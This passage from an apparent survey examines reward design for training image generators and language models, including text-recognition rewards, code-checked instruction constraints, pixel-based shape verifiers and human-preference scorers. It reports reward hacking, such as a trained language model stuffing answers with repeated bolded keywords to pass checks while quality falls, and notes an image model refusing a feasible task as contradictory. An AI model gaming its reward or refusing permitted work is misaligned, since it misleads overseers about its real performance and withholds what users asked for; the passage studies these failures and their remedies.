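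Two training experiments produced different gains in Chinese text from using an ordinary recogniser. Both started from the generator Qwen-Image and tested it on Chinese prompts from the OneIG benchmark. In the first, training on the transcript raised the share of well-formed characters from 89.4% to 94.5%, as measured by Zhu and colleagues' assessor. In the second, the share rose only from 81.2% to 82.2%, as measured by Chen and colleagues' verifier. The experiments used different assessors and training set-ups, and either difference could explain the gap.

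In both experiments, a reward that also judged the shape of each character did better. Chen and colleagues built a small network that compares each character with correct examples of the same one. It caught 551 of the 642 errors with 113 false alarms, and training on it raised the share of correct characters to 91.5%. The verifier that supplied the reward also produced that figure, so it could include gains from exploiting the verifier. However, a model trained on Zhu and colleagues' reward scored 91.9% on the same verifier, which suggests that shape-based rewards bring a real improvement. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) goes further and splits characters into their components, because an ordinary recogniser can give the same feedback for different errors within one character.

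### Style, placement and size

Both formulas take only a string as input, so they do not measure how or where the text appears. If a user asks for a hand-painted blue sign on a garden gate, black letters floating in the sky can earn the full reward. A developer can check placement by reading only part of the image. *TextRefine* does this for single-character edits by cropping the poster to the character's marked position before the recogniser runs. This works for editing an existing poster, where the position is known in advance, but a prompt for a new picture seldom includes coordinates.

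Style is harder to protect because, as Chen and colleagues point out, recognisers sometimes misread correct decorative lettering. Plain type therefore has an advantage even when the prompt asks for something else. Large, high-contrast letters should have a similar advantage, and a model could learn to let the text dominate the picture. Chen and colleagues call string-based rewards "easily gamed", though they cite earlier work for this and give no example. The side measures in the training runs above score whole images, so a moderate increase in letter size could leave them almost unchanged. To detect such a change, a developer would have to measure the area and position of the text before and after training, or ask people whether the lettering suits the scene.

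## Programs that read coloured shapes from pixels

Verifiable Visual Rewards (VVR, September 2026), by Li and colleagues, applies hand-written rules to pixel values, whereas the detector and text rewards depend on trained networks. Nobody can write such rules for cups or dogs, so VVR uses only pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background. Code has checked text against simple instructions in a similar way since 2023.

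### Word counts and other constraints on text

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Their benchmark, IFEval, contains 541 prompts, each with one or more of these instructions.

Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are fully verifiable. Suppose a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. The formatting marks make an exact comparison fail, so the program rejects a correct email. A looser check also tests versions of the response with the formatting marks, first line or last line removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. It accepts this email, but it can also accept a response that exceeds a word limit, because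 deleting a line may bring it under the limit. GPT-4 scored 76.9% under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one.

*Tulu 3* turned checks of this kind into a training reward. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes an all-or-nothing version. If a prompt asks for at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words, a response earns 1 for meeting both constraints and 0 otherwise. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues trained on prompts with several constraints each. One model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, their new benchmark with 58 constraints that were absent from training.

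The code checks the constraint but not the request that comes with it. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also asks for certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted passages. The trained model filled its answer with the keywords, repeated over and over in bold. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the loss of quality in five model set-ups. Training raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. In one small model, a stronger KL penalty kept quality at its starting level, but the IFBench score then rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

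Most remedies bring back a learned model. Pyatkin and colleagues raised or lowered the reward for passing responses using a preference scorer. This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, but the IFBench score reached only 30%. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a separate judgment of whether the response fulfils the intent of the instruction. *VerIF* (2025) combines code with a language-model judge, and removing the judge lowered the score on another instruction-following benchmark from 72% to 59%. Yoon and colleagues avoid an extra model. They give a bonus to responses whose likelihood under the starting model, given the request alone, is about the same as that of the model's own answers. Quality stayed at 4.59, and the IFBench score reached 34.6%.

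Code also can't check anything beyond the finished text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that following an instruction such as "read each file individually" leaves no trace in that text.

### Working backwards from a finished scene

Most constraints on text concern separate properties, so Pyatkin and colleagues could avoid contradictions by listing the pairs that conflict. Spatial requirements can conflict in threes even when every pair is compatible. For example, a scene can satisfy any two of "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A", but not all three. Li and colleagues therefore build the scene first and derive the task from it.

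The generator places objects on a canvas and gives each a colour, shape, position and size. It then lists every constraint that is true of the scene, using a library of 46 constraint types that cover colour and shape, counts, position, relative size, and contact or containment. It selects some of the true constraints and uses templates to turn them into a prompt. At least one picture satisfies the whole prompt, because the original scene does.

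One scene in the documentation contains three cyan circles, two yellow squares and two pink triangles. It also satisfies 15 constraints besides its colours, shapes and counts. For example, the pink triangles are in one row, and there are as many yellow squares as pink triangles. The longest prompt from this scene uses four of these constraints. It omits the number of yellow squares, so the image generator has to infer it from the number of pink triangles.

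A task is kept only if its program passes two tests. The program must accept a drawing of the original scene, and it must reject the same drawing after the generator changes one requirement, for example by requiring that the triangles not all be in one row. Every task in the released benchmarks passed both tests. The tests catch mistakes in the code, but only those that show up on clean computer drawings.

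Image generators sometimes refuse possible tasks as impossible. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused to draw nine red squares in one column but not all in the same row, on the grounds that the requirements were contradictory, although any vertical stack of nine squares satisfies both.

This method checks every phrase in the prompt, whereas the text constraints left the flower-shop question unchecked. Each prompt also forbids unrequested coloured objects, and the program enforces this. The GenEval reward does not, so it gives full marks to an image of three cups and an unrequested dog.

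### From pixels to a decision

The program first estimates the background colour from the edge of the image. It then assigns the remaining saturated pixels to eight colours by fixed hue ranges and, for each requested colour, produces a mask marking the pixels of that colour. After removing specks and filling small holes, it groups neighbouring pixels into connected regions, and each region becomes a candidate object.

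Fixed rules then classify each region's shape using measurements such as its width-to-height ratio, the share of its bounding box that it fills, and how convex its outline is. A circle is about as wide as it is tall and has a rounded outline, while a triangle leaves much of its box empty and has a centroid away from the box's centre. The program matches the candidates to the requested objects by colour and shape.

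Each constraint type has its own short function. The function for "left of" averages the horizontal positions in each group and requires a minimum gap between the two averages. "In the same row" limits the vertical distance between the objects' centres. "Closer than" compares the gaps between outlines and requires the smaller gap to be at most 90% of the larger and at least 4 pixels shorter.

Anyone can read these functions and look for images that would fool them. For example, the program may count one connected region as two touching objects if it has about twice the area of a single object. This rule prevents the program from rejecting correct images in which two circles merge at the edge, but it could also pass a single misshapen blob as two circles. Li and colleagues do not report that a model exploited this rule.

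### Strict and partial scores

The benchmark uses a strict score. Each constraint gets a decision d of 1 or 0, and the score is the product of all the decisions:

r_exact = d_1 × d_2 × … × d_n

One failure therefore makes the whole score 0. Because the untrained generator passed so few tasks, training uses a second score with partial credit. For a task with a spatial or other relation between objects, it is

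r_dense = ψ × (0.55 r_obj + 0.15 r_rel + 0.15 r_forbid + 0.10 r_extra + 0.05 r_bg)

The terms in brackets are partial scores from 0 to 1. They cover the requested objects, the relations between them, forbidden content, leftover coloured regions and the background. Within r_obj, the number of objects has the largest weight, at 45%. The penalty factor ψ multiplies the weighted sum:

ψ = (0.10 + 0.90 r_count) × (0.25 + 0.75 r_rel) × max(0, 1 − n_extra/N) × r_forbid

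Here r_count is the average count score, n_extra is the number of leftover regions and N is the number of requested objects.

A prompt might ask for a purple circle below a yellow square on a pale pink background. If the model draws both objects correctly but puts the circle above the square, only r_rel is 0, so the weighted sum is 0.85. The penalty factor is 1 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.25, and the reward is 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21. Without the factor, the misplaced circle would lower the reward by only 0.15, and a model could get most of the reward without learning to position objects. The factor also penalizes extra objects. In this task, one stray object at least halves the reward, and two reduce it to 0.

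A near miss gets a higher reward. The function for "below" requires a gap of 24 pixels between the centres by default, so a circle whose centre lies 12 pixels below the square's gets an r_rel of 0.5 and a reward of about 0.58. The strict score is 0 in both cases.

### How well the program agrees with people

The program is deterministic, but its thresholds come from human judgments. Li and colleagues used 3,947 human decisions to set the hue range of each colour name, the margin at which two objects count as touching, the tolerances that separate circles from squares, and the ratio at which one object counts as larger than another. They found no stable boundary in people's answers about absolute size, so the tasks only compare sizes. Setting thresholds from human labels is like training a very small model, so their error rate can only be measured on images that weren't used to set them.

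Two audits compared the program with human labels on generated images.

| Audit | Version of the program | Agreement with decisive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier audit, 528 images | An earlier version | 421 of 452 (93.1%) |
| Larger audit, 512 images | Version fixed before the audit | 454 of 508 (89.4%) |
| Larger audit, same images | Released version, calibrated with this audit | 481 of 508 (94.7%) |

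The 89.4% is the better guide to performance on new images, because the 94.7% was measured against labels the researchers had already used to adjust the program. The released version may do somewhat better than 89.4%. The larger audit is useful partly because two of its four generators had trained on earlier versions of the reward and so had a chance to learn the program's errors.

Each audit image tested a single constraint, and one annotator labelled it. The strict score requires every decision to be right, and the purple-circle task involves nine. If each decision were right 89.4% of the time and errors were independent, all nine would be right in about 36% of images. At 94.7%, the figure would be about 61%. Errors probably cluster in badly drawn images, so for most images the chance of getting all nine right should be higher than these figures.

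Benchmark results support that expectation for clean pictures. GPT-Image-2 passed 97.7% of the simplest fifth of the tasks, so the program wrongly rejected at most 2.3% of its images there. On harder tasks the model passed 65.7%, which raises that limit to 34.3%. These pass rates don't show how many images the program wrongly accepted.

### Which requests defeat image generators

Li and colleagues give each task a complexity score that grows with the number of constraints and the number of objects they involve. The scene with the cyan circles scores 27.3. The main benchmark, VVRBench, has 10,000 tasks with scores from 3 to 48. GPT-Image-2 solved 86.9% of these tasks. The best open-weight model, FLUX.2-dev, solved 19.2%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium solved 2.8%.

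A harder set of 720 tasks separates the strongest models. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst solved 21.4% of these and GPT-Image-2 solved 10.3%, while none of the Gemini models exceeded 7.4%. The models had little trouble with colours and shapes. Across seven commercial models, the average pass rate was 98% for colours, but 31% when two groups had to have the same number of objects and 34% when each object in one group had to contain a different object from another group.

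Unrequested objects were another common cause of failure. Even the best model obeyed the ban on them in only 62% of the hard tasks. In one simpler task, a model asked to draw a single orange circle on a pale pink background added vases, a bowl and an apple. Rejecting the image was correct because the prompt excluded other coloured objects, though a user who wanted an attractive picture might not mind them.

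### Training on easy and hard scenes

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using the same adaptation of GRPO as in the detector and text experiments, with a KL penalty. They prepared two sets of 100,000 tasks. Tasks in the easy set have a complexity of at most 20 and no more than one relation each, while the matched set has the same mix of difficulty as VVRBench. Both sets exclude the benchmark's tasks. The table gives the share of VVRBench tasks that each model solved.

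| Complexity of the task | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–16 | 12.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 16–21 | 1.2% | 45.5% | 59.2% |
| 21–26 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 45.6% |
| 26–31 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 38.4% |
| 31–48 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 21.8% |
| All tasks | 2.8% | 28.3% | 46.6% |

Training on easy tasks helped on scenes more complex than any in the training set, but the benefit shrank quickly as complexity increased. The partial scores help explain why. In the most complex range, the model trained on easy tasks had an average count score of 0.87 but got every count right in only 15% of scenes. The model trained on matched tasks scored 0.97 and got every count right in 48%. Even a small error rate per group leads to at least one wrong count in most large scenes, and the model learned to avoid such errors mainly by practising on large scenes.

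The program that gave the rewards also produced these scores, so human judgments are a useful separate check. Three annotators compared images from the untrained model and the model trained on easy tasks, without knowing which model made each image. On 40 shape prompts, they preferred the trained model 93.3% of the time, with ties counted as half. They chose the image they preferred given the prompt and did not count objects, but such a large margin would be hard to explain if the gain came mostly from images the program wrongly passed.

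### From shapes to ordinary prompts

Few users want a picture of a purple circle below a yellow square, so the reward's practical value depends on whether the skills carry over to ordinary pictures. Because the pixel program cannot score ordinary pictures, Li and colleagues used learned checks, which their reward was meant to avoid.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on matched tasks |
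|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.616 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| GenEval 2 | 0.237 | 0.268 | 0.360 |
| Accuracy of rendered text | 0.476 | 0.587 | 0.536 |
| HPSv3 (human preference) | 7.689 | 8.275 | 7.997 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 0.929 | 1.114 | 1.109 |
| HPSv2.1 (human preference) | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.291 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.517 | 5.483 | 5.472 |

On GenEval, the model trained on easy tasks also beat a model trained on the GenEval 2 reward, which relies on a vision-language judge. The latter scored 0.688, although its training prompts named real objects. It trailed mainly on position, by 0.150, and counting, by 0.103, both of which the shape tasks exercise. The easy-task model's gain over the untrained model is smaller than the one Liu and colleagues achieved by training directly on GenEval's detector, but it is better evidence of real improvement because the detector played no part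 in the reward. The detector could still be biased towards the easy-task model, because training on plain scenes may lead to simpler, better separated objects, which are easier to detect even when the count was already right.

The rise in text accuracy is harder to explain, since the shape prompts contain no lettering. Training may have made the model follow prompts more closely in general. These comparisons with the untrained model also lack error ranges.

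The harder, matched set of training tasks produced a much higher score than the easy set on GenEval 2, whose prompts combine several requirements, but lower scores on GenEval, rendered text and HPSv3. A developer who chose between the sets by VVRBench accuracy alone would pick the matched set and lose some of the improvement on simpler requests.

The human comparison also covered 160 ordinary prompts from four other sources. Annotators preferred the model trained on easy tasks 71.6% of the time (95% interval 65.9% to 77.1%). When two annotators both chose an image, they agreed in 83.8% of cases on average. The preference was weakest on the GenEval prompts, at 62.9%, with a lower bound of 50.4%. The annotators' preferences therefore support the claim of a general improvement more firmly than the gain on any one benchmark.

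### Flat objects and mixed rewards

After training on easy shape tasks, the model also drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, and its scores on HPSv2.1 and the Aesthetic Score fell slightly. The reward probably encourages this flatness, because evenly coloured shapes are easier for the program to identify. In one image from another model, a circle faded from purple to pink, so the purple mask covered only its upper part, which the shape rules classified as a triangle. The shape prompts also don't mention light, texture or depth, so the program doesn't reward them.

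Mixing the shape tasks with another reward reduced this side effect. Li and colleagues compared a model trained on the GenEval 2 reward alone with one trained on equal numbers of GenEval 2 prompts and easy shape tasks. The mixture brought back the shading on the vase and scored higher on all ten measures outside VVR. The GenEval 2 score rose from 0.454 to 0.478, although the model had seen half as many GenEval 2 prompts. Some of the ten differences are too small to distinguish from chance, but the gains on HPSv2.1 and ImageReward are not. Annotators preferred the mixture on ordinary prompts 58.6% of the time (interval 52.6% to 64.6%).

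Other mixtures raised one score but lowered another. Adding shape tasks to the text reward raised GenEval from 0.625 to 0.678 but lowered text accuracy from 0.962 to 0.941. Adding them to a combination of five rewards raised GenEval 2 from 0.342 to 0.383 but lowered text accuracy from 0.856 to 0.826. Li and colleagues attribute the drops in text accuracy to the smaller share of prompts from the original sources.

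These experiments show that shape tasks are useful for training, but not that the exact check is the reason. The tasks' new prompts, controlled difficulty and strong emphasis on counting and position could also contribute. None of the reported runs isolates the effect of the check by training on the same shape prompts with a detector or a vision-language judge as the scorer. If a learned scorer produced the same transfer, the benefit would come from the tasks, and the pixel program would mainly be a way to score them with little compute.

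Li and colleagues suggest extending the method to more shapes, textures, three-dimensional objects and motion. Each extension needs new rules, and people have to decide where their boundaries lie. This is manageable for a hexagon or a striped square, but a cup's appearance varies with viewpoint, material and lighting. Hand-written rules for recognising cups would have to handle that variation, which is the problem that led developers to use trained detectors.

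## Scorers trained on human preferences

No one has written rules that decide whether a picture is attractive, so developers ask people to choose between two images for the same prompt and train a network, called a preference scorer, to predict these choices. The scorer takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are widely used examples. Researchers also use preference scorers to check for side effects of other rewards, as in the detector, text and shape experiments.

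### From votes to a score

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes the web app that collected the votes used to train PickScore. A user wrote a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. For *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), hired contractors ranked images from different generators. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators rated each image for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images.

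| Scorer | Who chose | Choices between pairs | Source of the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 4,375 users of the web app | 583,747 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, versions of Stable Diffusion XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
| HPSv2 | 57 contractors | 798,090, including the test set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, COCO photographs |
| ImageReward | Annotators recruited through a data company | 136,892 | Stable Diffusion |

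All three scorers use the same model of choice, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If images A and B have the scores s_A and s_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Suppose two pictures of a lighthouse have scores of 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring picture. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%.

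Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each vote is −log P(chosen image). The loss is 0.31 if a voter picks the lighthouse with the score of 2, and 1.31 if the voter picks the other one. If 73 of 100 voters choose the first image, a score difference of about 1 gives the lowest average loss. Kirstain and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each image.

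The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so no particular score marks an image as acceptable. Voters still pick one of the two images even if both lighthouses lean at an impossible angle.

### Where human choice is the target

If a developer wants images that people like, votes for the more attractive picture are direct evidence of taste. An object detector's boxes, by comparison, are only a proxy for whether an image shows three cups. The scorer's weakness is that it has to predict choices nobody has made, often about images unlike those the voters saw.

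On data similar to their training data, these scorers predict a person's preferences about as well as another person does. PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on held-out votes, with half credit when only the user or only the scorer declared a tie. People who had not written the prompts reached 68.0%, and random answers reached 56.8%. HPSv2 matched 83.3% of the choices in its own test set, where a single person agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv2's accuracy fell to 65.7%, but two annotators there agreed with each other 65.3% of the time.

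PickScore is also useful for choosing among finished images. Kirstain and colleagues generated several images per prompt, varying the starting noise and slightly rewording the prompt, and kept the one with the highest score. Human raters preferred the selected image to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Because selection does not change the generator, the scorer rates images much like those it was trained on.

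Reinforcement learning is harder for a scorer because it changes the generator and compares images from the same model, which tend to be similar in quality. People also disagree more about images of similar quality. In the HPSv2 test set, Wu and colleagues found 93.1% agreement between annotators when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but 65.2% when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A scorer can therefore be accurate on a mixed test set but inaccurate on the close comparisons that matter in training.

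What a score can represent also depends on who voted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their 57 annotators may share biases and that the prompts neglect areas such as logos and graphic design. An ordinary scorer also gives everyone the same ranking, although individual tastes differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the user identifiers in the Pick-a-Pic data to fit separate rewards for 631 people. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that training on PickScore may produce more sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable images even when the prompt does not ask for them.

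A scorer can predict taste correctly and still reward something the user did not request, such as an attractive face in a picture of a tired accountant. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested HPSv3, a later scorer, on real portraits that people had rated for beauty. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the beauty ratings, so beauty accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Because the portraits are photographs, defects in generated images cannot explain the link. Voters may well like attractive faces, in which case the scorer is predicting their taste correctly.

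Each vote also reflects both how attractive an image is and how well it matches the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt. If a prompt asks for three cups and most voters prefer a beautiful picture of four to a dull picture of three, a scorer that predicts their votes perfectly will score the picture with the wrong count higher.

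### One image generator trained on four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared a preference scorer with other rewards by training the same image generator, Janus-Pro, separately on each. The preference scorer was HPSv2. The second reward used Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text. The third, ORM, came from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The last run combined HPSv2 with the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight scores throughout.

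| Training reward | Scores that improved | Scores that fell | Typical appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score | Object detection, prompt match | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours, poorly placed or damaged objects |
| Grounding DINO | Object detection | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects, less variety and realism |
| ORM | Prompt match | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects, less variety and realism |
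| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | Moderate, steadier gains | No clear overall pattern | Colours still oversaturated |

PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, which estimates how well an image fits its prompt, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPSv2 run because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards. Janus-Pro showed similar trade-offs with 7 billion parameters as with 1 billion.

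Some faults appeared with all four rewards. The images contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines of the same object, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues regard these structural artifacts as a common form of reward hacking because the images still received high rewards.

The experiment gives clearer evidence that the rewards failed to remove artifacts than that they caused them. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images, the small model scored 0.355 for realism before training, and its four trained versions scored between 0.410 and 0.481. The larger model started at 0.547 and fell to 0.475 with HPSv2 and 0.517 with the detector, but rose with ORM and with the combined reward. A weak generator's images may have so many faults that even a flawed reward improves them, while the same reward may make a stronger generator's images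 worse.

### A test on clean and flawed images

To test the scorers directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged one to be free of artifacts and the other to contain them. A scorer received 1 point for rating the clean image higher, half a point for a tie, and 0 for rating the flawed image higher. Its accuracy is the average number of points per pair.

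| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random guessing would pick the clean image in about 101 pairs, give or take 7, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than chance. The Aesthetic Score gave the flawed image a higher score more often than the clean one. The result for DeQA also matters for the detector and text experiments, which relied on it to find side effects. DeQA may miss an extra limb if the limb is sharp and well textured.

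The detector's accuracy of 0.58 instead reflects its many ties. It gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because it found the same objects in each. In the other 59 pairs, it scored the clean image higher 46 times (78%). UnifiedReward also scored the clean image higher in 78% of the pairs where its two scores differed. These two scorers mostly missed the faults, whereas the Aesthetic Score tended to reward them. In training, a tie is less harmful than a higher score for the flawed image, because it gives the model no extra reward for producing the fault.

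ImageReward did much better than HPSv2, although both learned from human choices. Preference data can therefore carry some information about malformed objects. ImageReward may have done better because its annotators had to rate fidelity separately before they ranked the images. Xu and colleagues also list distorted, incomplete and duplicated body parts among the problems they wanted the scorer to address. The test does not isolate this cause, since the two scorers also differ in their networks and training images.

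### Evidence for ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues developed, uses a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with an instruction to look for unrealistic artifacts. The reward is

r = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

where p_yes and p_no are the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the image contains artifacts. The researchers did not retrain the model. They started with a one-sentence question, and an automatic procedure rewrote it repeatedly, keeping the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones. The example they give of a final instruction mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

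This procedure used about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues do not say whether these images are separate from the 202 test pairs. If the sets overlap, 0.80 probably overestimates the accuracy on new images. The overestimate should be limited because a short instruction cannot store the answer for each image, but the procedure may have selected wording that happened to suit the test pairs.

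Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised WISE's realism score in every run.

| Training reward | 1B model, alone | 1B model, with ArtifactReward | 7B model, alone | 7B model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

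These gains are large, but another learned judge produced the scores. GPT-4o grades WISE, and fine-tuned models grade the two other benchmarks in the study, LMM4LMM and EvalAlign. Among the measured results, only those on the 202 pairs use human labels. Hong and colleagues show example images with fewer visible faults, but report no human comparison of the trained generators.

GPT-4o may also share some of the biases the study describes. On the small model, it gave its highest aesthetic score, 0.612, to the run trained on HPSv2 alone, whose images the researchers call oversaturated. Adding ArtifactReward lowered that score to 0.547. The improvement in realism is plausible because the reward targets it directly, but a blind comparison by people would be better evidence of how large the improvement is.

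### Rising scores and nearly identical images

One experiment with Liu and colleagues' method used PickScore as the reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On test prompts, the average score rose from 21.72 to 23.41 without a KL penalty and to 23.31 with one. The researchers also scored images generated from the varied DrawBench prompts.

| Score on DrawBench | Before training | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
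|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.34 | 23.56 | 23.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.66 |

All five scores rose in both runs, even though the images converged on a single style in the run without the penalty. In that run, different random starting points produced nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. The penalty prevented this collapse, and PickScore on the test prompts was only 0.1 points lower with it.

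The five scores did not reflect the loss of diversity because each one rates one image at a time. Twelve near-copies of a good picture receive the same average as twelve different pictures of equal quality. The votes have the same limitation because each compares two individual images rather than measuring the variety of a set. A model maximises its expected reward by always producing the image the scorer rates highest.

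The noise that GRPO adds during generation does not prevent the collapse. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) explains that the noise schedule fixes the amount of randomness in each generation step. That amount can stay constant while the finished images become more alike. A developer has to compare images with one another to detect the change. *ReNFT* (2026), which proposes a way to restore diversity after training, makes this comparison with 12 images for each of 100 prompts.

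### Comparing images instead of scoring them

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, changed how the reward is used in training. They argue that scorers often give similar images nearly equal scores, and that GRPO then inflates the differences when it divides by the standard deviation, an effect they call "illusory advantage". For example, scores of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, whose differences are 100 times as large.

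Their method replaces the scores with comparisons. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think takes two images from the same group and picks the better one. After it has compared every pair, each image's reward is its win rate:

w_i = (number of comparisons that image i wins) / (G − 1)

where G is the group size. GRPO then computes the advantages from these win rates as usual.

The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check images against detailed requirements in each prompt.

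| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

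With HPSv2 as the reward, the images became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward's scores made them unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues saw neither fault with Pref-GRPO. The Pref-GRPO reward did not use GenEval's detector or CLIP, so the gain on GenEval is useful evidence that the model follows prompts better. On UniGenBench, Gemini agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 sampled judgments, so the UniGenBench result also has some human support.

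Evidence for better image quality is weaker. Wang and colleagues present PickScore and the Aesthetic Score as independent measures, but both scores also rose in the HPSv2 run that produced oversaturated images, so their further rise under Pref-GRPO is hard to interpret. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of filling in missing parts of images, also suggests that HPSv2 and many other scorers share biases.

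The argument about illusory advantages is also incomplete. If the comparisons are consistent, four images have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, no matter how similar the images are. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. With scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.340, the last image would get an advantage of 1.73 from its score but only 1.34 from its win rate.

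The run that converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates kept the same scorer, which helps separate the effect of the reward's form from that of the scorer. The dark style largely disappeared, but the conversion added only 0.70 points on UniGenBench. Replacing the scorer with direct comparisons added another 5.14. The form of the reward seems to matter for stability, but most of the gain in following prompts came from the different judge.

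Direct comparison takes more compute because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Eight images require 28 comparisons and 16 require 120. In one set-up, the reward step took 7 seconds instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16. When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This test does not show how the method handles a bias shared by all comparisons.

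### Retraining the scorer against the generator

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) addressed extrapolation more directly by updating the scorer as the generator changed. The researchers used Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, to produce eight reference images for each prompt. During training, they compared PickScore's average scores for the references and the generator's new images. If the new images scored higher, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two sets apart. The reward is adversarial because the scorer is trained to reject the generator's new images.

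The base model, Stable Diffusion 3, had a PickScore of 21.70. Ordinary training raised it to 22.82 and adversarial training to 22.78, so the two results were almost the same by the original scorer. But when Mao and colleagues had 12 people compare images for 100 prompts, the adversarially trained model won 70% of the comparisons of image quality, meaning fidelity, structural soundness and freedom from artifacts.

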